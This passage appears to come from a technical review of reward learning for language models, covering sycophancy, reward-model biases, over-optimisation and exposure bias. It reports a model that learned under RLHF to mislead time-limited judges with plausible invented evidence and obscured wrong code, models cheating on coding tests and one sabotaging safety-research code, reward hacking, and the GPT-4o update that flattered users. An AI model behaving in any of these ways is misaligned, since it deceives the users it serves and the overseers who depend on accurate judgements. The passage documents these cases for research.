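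When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly and favors the group of answers with the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose answers that correct the user all score 0, while 90% of answers that agree score −1 and the other 10% score 5. The agreeing answers average −0.4, and with β at 10, training makes them slightly rarer. With β at 1, the few that score 5 outweigh the rest, and agreement becomes much more common.

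Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers to judges' comparisons of the two. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the judges' average log odds of choosing them are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if 60% of judges choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% choose it in the tenth, the average log odds are slightly negative.

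The researchers tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and on roughly 30–40% of prompts the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports the predicted direction of change, although these reward models scored the correcting answers higher on average for most prompts.

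Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts β · log(m₁ / m₀) from the reward of each agreeing answer whenever that quantity is positive. In the first invented example, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting that the user's belief is false and that an answer endorses it. They did not train a policy with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

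Reinforcement learning isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training preserved most of this ranking of sources.

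By contrast, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with further training, even if only supervised fine-tuning, gave them up more often than its pretrained version did at the same level of certainty. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave in most, and preference training with DPO reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at each later stage. Demonstrations can evidently teach a model to give in as well. The study covers multiple-choice questions and mostly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to larger models that reason before answering.

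### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a large-scale case of sycophancy in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

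The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

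OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of users' positive response. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

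Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to favour an answer that repeats it. This fits thumbs-up data, which comes from users rating answers to their own prompts. A paid judge would at least sometimes disagree with the user.

### Expressed uncertainty

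Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models treat an answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models significantly favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models chose it over a wrong one less often, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

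On the Suez question, a reward model with this bias would score "The answer is 1859" above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1859", although the second is less misleading. It might even score the confident wrong date above a hedged but correct "1869". Reinforcement learning on these scores would teach the policy to sound sure whether or not it had the right date. The test covers hedged answers but not a plain "I don't know", which raises separate questions about when a model should abstain.

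The experiment compares reward models with a standard the researchers set, without human judges. It therefore can't show whether people dislike hedging or the reward models learned a shortcut, for instance because confident answers in the training data were more often correct.

### Values carried over from pretraining

Some of a reward model's preferences come from what the underlying language model learned before preference training, which doesn't erase all of it, rather than from the judges or patterns in their choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

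A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training.

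They then trained their own reward models, changing only the base model and the preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but that training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

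One-word replies are an unusual test, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a mistake. But if two reward models learn from the same choices and still disagree, the choices can't explain the disagreement. Most comparisons concern things like code, facts and style, and probably give little information about such values, so the reward model gets them from its base model. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that also has inherited values.

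### Correcting a known bias

Developers can balance the training data so that long answers win about as often as they lose. Balancing may explain some of the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found. If longer answers are better on average, a dataset in which they win only half the time will teach the reward model to penalize length when quality is equal. Balancing also works only for features that developers have thought to measure.

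Another method uses counterfactual pairs, in which one feature changes and the rest stays as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for a language model to rewrite answers this way. Under one instruction, the model makes an answer vaguer by touching briefly on more topics. Under another, it makes the answer more concrete while keeping it about as long as the vague version, so the two differ in vagueness but not much in length. Developers can use such pairs to test or train a reward model.

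*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests a modified reward model on rewrites based on 300 pairs from RewardBench 2. The model favored neither the longer nor the shorter of two rewrites with the same content, and it became better at rejecting off-topic ones. Such tests depend on the quality of the rewrites, since a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also add information or mistakes.

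Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They take the list of numbers, h, from which the final layer computes the score, and average it over wordy answers and over concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

For a score η · h, the correction subtracts (η · p)(p · h), the part due to p. In the mathematics test, this narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

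A similar correction for hedging reduced that bias in all five models. After the correction, the models still scored plain answers above hedged ones when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored hedged answers higher when that ranking had been wrong. The method did not work well for sycophancy, probably because no single direction represents agreement with a false belief.

The simplest correction for length is to subtract a penalty for every token during reinforcement learning. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading Skywork reward model and penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without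 the penalty, expressed confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

A likely explanation is that hedges take up tokens, and this reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to favour confident wrong answers over hedged ones. Once extra length was penalised, the model being trained could keep its score up by sounding sure. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the model shifts from exploiting one bias to exploiting another.

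Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of benchmark answers can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another bias or overcorrects, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. Developers often use such a set to estimate how much a reward model relies on length, then subtract that amount, so measuring again on the same answers is bound to give a good result. But the trained policy writes different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it removed a bias without creating another problem. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to select or train the answers of at least two policies, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in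 the results.

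## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect reward

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Picking answers by score favours both kinds, so the picked answers tend to be overrated, even if the reward model's errors average to zero over all answers.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random answer then has an average quality of 0 and an average error of 0. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of about 2.5, but only half of that is quality and the rest is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind:

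average quality of answers with score s = s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. With a noisier reward model, a smaller share of the score reflects real quality, but quality still rises with the score. Errors like these make training less useful than it looks, but they don't make the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues suggest that quality can fall because the reward model's errors grow as answers become more unusual. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learned to add points for length. Training then pushes the policy toward answers longer than any in the data. At some length the extra words stop helping, but the score keeps going up.

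Over-optimisation and reward hacking are both examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the reward model's score still rises while real quality falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a policy a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Some papers, including *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), use the two terms interchangeably, but one can occur without the other. For example, a policy may pad its answers to gain points while its accuracy improves enough to raise overall quality. Quality can also fall because of many small errors that don't form any recognisable way of exploiting the reward.

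### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

Stiennon and colleagues saw the whole pattern when they trained a range of policies to summarize Reddit posts. They trained the policies against an early version of their reward model, with a weaker KL penalty for some than for others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labelers' preference for them fell further and further short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

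The most heavily trained policies wrote in a style that labelers would not have wanted. One Reddit user wanted to learn gymnastics, and the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of different posts used the same odd phrases, strings of question marks, and pleas for help. They still gave the rough gist of each post, which suggests that the reward model rewarded relevant content but had not learned to penalise this kind of writing.

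Rewards that aren't learned can have this problem too. The team also selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models.

### Measuring the decline with a synthetic judge

Tracing such a curve precisely takes a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer that the gold model scored higher was labeled as the better one. The team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against a proxy and measured the true reward with the gold model.

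The results followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how much the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants differ between the two methods. The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best, without deriving them from theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

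Applying the best-of-n formula requires knowing how far the method moves the policy. The usual expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound. The true divergence can be smaller if the model has only a few possible answers. In the earlier Suez example, the flawed reward model scored the long answer, which had the wrong date, highest, and the starting model gave that answer with probability 0.3. Best-of-16 would return it 99.7% of the time, at a divergence of only 1.18 nats.

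The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the peak comes at a d of 1.67, or 2.8 nats:

| Number of answers, n | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 |

In this example, increasing the number of answers from 16 to 43 gains almost nothing, and increasing it to 60,000 loses most of the benefit. Someone who looked only at the proxy's score would see it rise the whole way.

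For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a d of about 2.7 (7.4 nats), and the gain is about 1.36.

Results for single questions follow the curves less closely. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Its top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, which the gold model scored well below the sponge. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model scored this one above the sponge, but it is itself only a reward model and can also be wrong.

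### What changes the curve

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A modest fall in β lets training go much further safely. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve it.

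Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mild evidence against the worry that larger policies are automatically better at exploiting a given reward model. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expect the formulas may no longer hold for models that can.

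Divergence isn't a good way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and some of that movement may have been unrelated to the reward. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much closer. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges.

Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of model size. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They prove that, if the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain in quality can't exceed either of two limits:

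gain ≤ σ√(2K)

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the first limit is the smallest value of this expression. For best-of-16, the limit is 1.92σ. Choosing the truly best of 16 answers would gain 1.77σ, so the limit is fairly tight.

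The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect reading of the data can only pick the best of those, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log N. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by just 37%. The two limits also suggest that a developer should let the divergence grow roughly in line with log(pM), since training further adds risk without much possible benefit.

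To test the data limit, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M, even when the team made about a third of the labels wrong, but for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. The theory also simplifies by treating the quality of every answer as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a similar third one. It gives a ceiling on quality but doesn't predict the decline that follows.

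### What the KL penalty can and can't do

The standard defence is a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. But Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early. For a given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalised policies got higher proxy scores, so the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum discussion of the paper, leogao says that the result also appeared in other environments but not with some other training settings, and that the team is less confident in it than in the other results.

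Even if a penalty is only a way to stop early, it can be useful, because developers have to stop somewhere. But it doesn't show them where quality peaks, so they still need an independent measure of quality.

The size of the reward model's rare, extreme errors sets a more basic limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero, so very large values are rare but not negligible. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

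Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with a probability of 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way except that one answer in a hundred scores above 1,000. Those answers average 1,500, which raises the overall average reward by about 15, and the divergence is only 0.15 nats. Under another policy, one answer in 100,000 scores above a million. The average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most 0.02.

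Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any target for average reward while staying within any permitted divergence from the starting model, however small. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting model can hardly be any better than it, so nearly all the extra reward is error, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence raises true quality without limit.

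The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found no clear sign of them. Scores of ordinary text from a chat model were close to normally distributed. A computer search for high-scoring strings of tokens found nothing dangerous either. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out worse ones.

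These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who saw quality fall with what were probably light-tailed reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors aren't independent of quality. The features that earn undeserved reward, such as excessive length, may also make the answer worse. That would fit the long, eccentric Reddit summaries. It would also mean that quality could fall even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

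Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case. Rubric rewards like those Gunjal and colleagues used are already capped, since an answer can't meet more than all of its criteria. But a policy can still satisfy the criteria while missing their point. A cap can also introduce errors when some outcomes matter far more than others. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would learn to ignore huge losses if its rewards had a floor.

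### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained separately tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar answers, so disagreement between them can be a sign that their scores are unreliable. Developers can score each answer with a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three reward models score the long Suez answer 3, 2.5 and −1, and the short answer 1.2, 1 and 0.8. The averages are 1.5 and 1, so ranking by average puts the long answer first, even though its date is wrong. Ranking by lowest score puts the short answer, which has the right date, first, with 0.8 against −1. Subtracting half the variance from each average also puts the short answer first, with about 1 against −0.1.

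*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. With best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members removed over-optimisation completely. Averaging the scores did not remove it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. The penalty therefore seems to work better combined with an ensemble than it did alone in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

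Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. Sharing one network with several final layers, each of which outputs its own score, takes less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three such layers reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, and it needed one pass through the training data where the separate models had three.

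Similar caution can help when language models grade answers against rubrics. In the medical experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues described earlier, averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than ignoring the few answers on which the judges disagreed most.

Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share. Reward models trained on the same choices will all learn the judges' biases, and those built on the same language model may inherit the same values from it. It's also unclear whether an ensemble is the best use of computing power. Comparing it with a single reward model the size of one member doesn't settle that. When someone asked whether ten small reward models would beat one that was ten times larger, leogao guessed that a simple ensemble would do a lot worse.

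### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also correct the reward model as the policy changes. They collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. If the policy has started writing strange summaries, judges will see them and rank them lower.

In their 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward predictors only on comparisons collected at the start, and the resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up endless rallies. The early clips showed agents playing badly and evidently taught the predictor only part of what makes for good play. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

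Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate how much fresh labels could help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than a single reward model would give. With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 2.7, one reward model gives a gain of 1.36 and two in succession give 2.30. The improvement comes from using each reward model only over the early part of its curve, where quality still rises steeply. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many stages, since the predicted gain would grow without limit, and the researchers did not test it by training in stages.

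Fresh labels have limits. In this analysis they leave α unchanged, so ordinary noise in the scores still wastes part of the optimisation. They also take time and money to collect, and collecting them continuously isn't always best. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches as part of an effort to improve label quality. Most importantly, fresh labels correct the reward model only where judges can tell that an answer is bad.

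### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model to exploit, but it still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. As the policy diverged from the starting model, its win rate followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence.

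The result makes sense because errors in what the policy learns from the choices directly affect its answers. The policy can also drift toward answers that no judge has seen, because the DPO loss allows it.

Length is again part of the problem. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of several errors the policies could exploit.

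### When judges can't see the decline

Each of these experiments had a way to detect the drop in quality. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers could see that the summaries were bad, and the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and leogao suggests that this mismatch may account for most of the difficulty.

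In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked judges to assess a model's work on two tasks where the researchers already knew the right answers. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and judges with Python experience had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked. Judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

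The team used two reward models for the questions. One had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The programming task had too little human data for a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

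| Training reward | Change in judges' approval | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | Judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

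The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so the higher approval didn't reflect better answers. Judges did worse than chance when they assessed answers from the model trained with the specialised reward model.

Wen and colleagues looked into how the answers had become more convincing. Before reinforcement learning, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong option, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more plausible. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed while failing the full set. The judges weren't being lazy, since they used the whole three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

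Training rewarded whatever persuaded an imperfect judge, much as in the theory of deceptive inflation described earlier, so the models could have learned to mislead without intending to. When the team trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

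This kind of failure is harder to notice than the one in the Reddit summaries, because the usual check is to ask people whether the answers have improved. If the same judges provided new labels, they would again favor the persuasive wrong answers. The team also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on these models.

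The evidence is limited to policies with 7 billion parameters, tasks that were difficult for the time allowed, and judges who could say only whether an answer was right. Judges might have done better with more time or expertise, or the ability to point out particular mistakes.

### Cheating on automatically checked tasks

The programming result partly reflects a separate problem, because a program computed the reward during training. When a reward comes from tests, a model can cheat by passing them without doing the task, for example by writing code that works only for the tested cases. More preference data would not help, because the fault is in the tests rather than in a reward model. The remedy is to improve the tests or to find and penalise the cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved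 in other settings, and in some cases tried to sabotage code meant for safety research.

Developers have been working on the problem since. MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) covers Anthropic's efforts with models that take shortcuts to a high score during training. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a count of cheating includes only the cases that investigators could detect. It is also weak evidence about learned rewards, where the trained model may do exactly what the judges approved of and still be wrong.

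## The argument that imitation is not enough

A learned reward can go wrong through the judges' choices, the fitted model or the training that follows, so developers need a reason not to stop at supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons. Supervised training treats serious and trivial errors alike, it makes the model copy poor demonstrations along with good ones, and the model's writing can get worse when it has to continue its own text. Other researchers add that people can judge work they couldn't do themselves, and that demonstrations don't show a model what to avoid. Each claim could be true without the others, and some support a simpler remedy than reinforcement learning.

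### Serious and trivial errors can cost the same

Suppose a demonstration reads "The canal opened to ships in 1869". If the model splits its probability evenly between "ships" and "vessels", its loss on that word is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The loss on the year is the same if the model splits its probability evenly between "1869" and "1859". A reader wouldn't mind "vessels", but the second split would give them the wrong year half the time.

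In Stiennon and colleagues' data, likelihood was a poor guide to quality. They measured how often labelers preferred the summary to which a supervised model assigned the higher probability. For pairs of summaries written by a small supervised model, the probabilities from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model matched the labelers' choices 62% of the time, and a reward model of the same size matched them 71% of the time. For pairs written by a policy trained with human feedback, the figures were 47% and 62%, so likelihood did no better than chance. This is partly because every extra token lowers the probability of a text. The shorter summary had the higher likelihood about 70% of the time, while labelers slightly favoured the longer one.

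The problem should shrink as models improve, because the unequal importance of errors matters when the model has to make some. With enough data and capacity, the best fit reproduces the demonstrators' own probabilities. If they always write "1869", the model will too, and it will remain uncertain only about whether to write "ships" or "vessels".

Even then, a reward model isn't the only remedy. People could mark a wrong year in a sentence, and developers could give that token more weight in supervised training. This would be more precise than RLHF, which normally gives a whole answer one score. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) lists this single score among the reasons that reinforcement learning is hard, because the algorithm has to work out which parts of the answer earned it.

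Goldberg also considers a related complaint, that imitation penalises a good answer just for using different words from the demonstration. The complaint is intuitive, but Goldberg doubts it matters much, since supervised fine-tuning works well in practice.

### Poor demonstrations count as much as good ones

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for the Suez question give 1869 and 20% give 1859. The best fit assigns the two years probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for an average loss of 0.50. A model that gave 1869, the correct year, 99% of the time would have a loss of 0.93, so further training on these demonstrations would make it less accurate.

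Developers can correct some of this when they sample from the model. Lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, which favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong year would appear 6% of the time instead of 20%, and at zero it would never appear. But this relies on the good answers being the same. If eight different good answers each have a probability of 10% and one stock bad answer has 20%, lowering the temperature makes the bad answer more likely.

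Another option is to filter the data, which takes human judgment but no reinforcement learning. If a judge correctly sorts good demonstrations from poor ones 90% of the time, keeping only those the judge rates as good raises the share of good demonstrations from 80% to 97%.

RLHF is also vulnerable to human error, because judges make mistakes. But as described earlier, it can train a model to almost always give the answer that most judges prefer, which removes minority errors as well as minority preferences. If 80% of judges prefer "1869" to "1859" and the starting model finds the two equally likely, the best policy with a KL weight of 0.1 gives 1859, the wrong year, less than once in a million answers.

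Careful writing can be a poor demonstration if it was written for another purpose. The summaries in a standard news summarisation dataset are the highlights that news sites print with their articles. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Adjusting for length shrank the difference but didn't remove it. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article. Many highlights were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset omits. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have the same faults.

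### Errors can compound

During supervised fine-tuning, a model always predicts the next token of text that a demonstrator wrote. When the model is later used, it has to continue text that it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The theory comes from work on imitation learning for tasks such as driving. Let ε be the chance that a learner makes a mistake at any given step while it is still in situations that the expert would reach, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t then causes T − t + 1 errors, so the expected total is at most

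ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This expected total grows in proportion to εT². If the learner instead recovers immediately from each mistake, the total is only εT. When ε is 0.01 and T is 100, εT² is 100 and εT is 1.

The larger figure is only the order of the bound, and a task with 100 steps can't contain more than 100 errors. If a learner has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers, it gets 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, which is still far more than one.

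One algorithm, DAgger, moves from the larger bound toward the smaller one by letting the learner act, then asking an expert what the learner should have done in each situation it reached. The learner then practises recovering from its own mistakes, though this helps only where recovery is possible. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, so it can lower the probability of continuations that lead to bad answers. But DAgger needs no reward, so compounding errors are an argument for training on the model's own text, whether or not a reward model scores it.

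It isn't clear how well these bounds describe language models. A car that leaves the road may be unable to return, but a writer who gives the wrong year can correct it in the next sentence, and pretraining text contains many such corrections. If a model has a 50% chance of recovering at each step after a mistake, the expected number of wrong steps in the example falls from 37 to about 2. Also, an unusual choice of word often isn't a mistake.

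Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and each repetition can make the next more likely. This looks like a compounding error, but researchers disagree about whether exposure bias causes it. It also differs from the failure of a badly trained driving program, which drifts further and further off course.

### Judging can be easier than demonstrating

A person who can't write a good sonnet may still be able to tell which of two sonnets is better. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Christiano and colleagues used it in their 2017 experiments, where people who could not have moved a simulated robot's joints through a backflip by hand taught it to do one by comparing about 900 pairs of short clips.

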